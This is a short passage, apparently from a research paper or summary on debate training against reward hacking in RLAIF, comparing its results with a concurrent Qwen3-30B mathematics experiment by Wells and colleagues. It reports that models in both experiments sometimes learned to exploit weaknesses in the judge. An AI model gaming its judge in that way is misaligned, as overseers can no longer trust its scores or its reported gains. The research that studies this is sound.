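*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also used a baseline with no critic, an upper limit based on the answer key and a judge weaker than the debaters. In both experiments, models sometimes learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. Wells and colleagues' model, Qwen3-30B, became more accurate on mathematics problems during debate training. It could already solve most of the problems before training, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The paper suggests they did this because the problems were too easy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to reason within 768 tokens, so the comparison with the baseline is more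 informative than the rise in accuracy alone.
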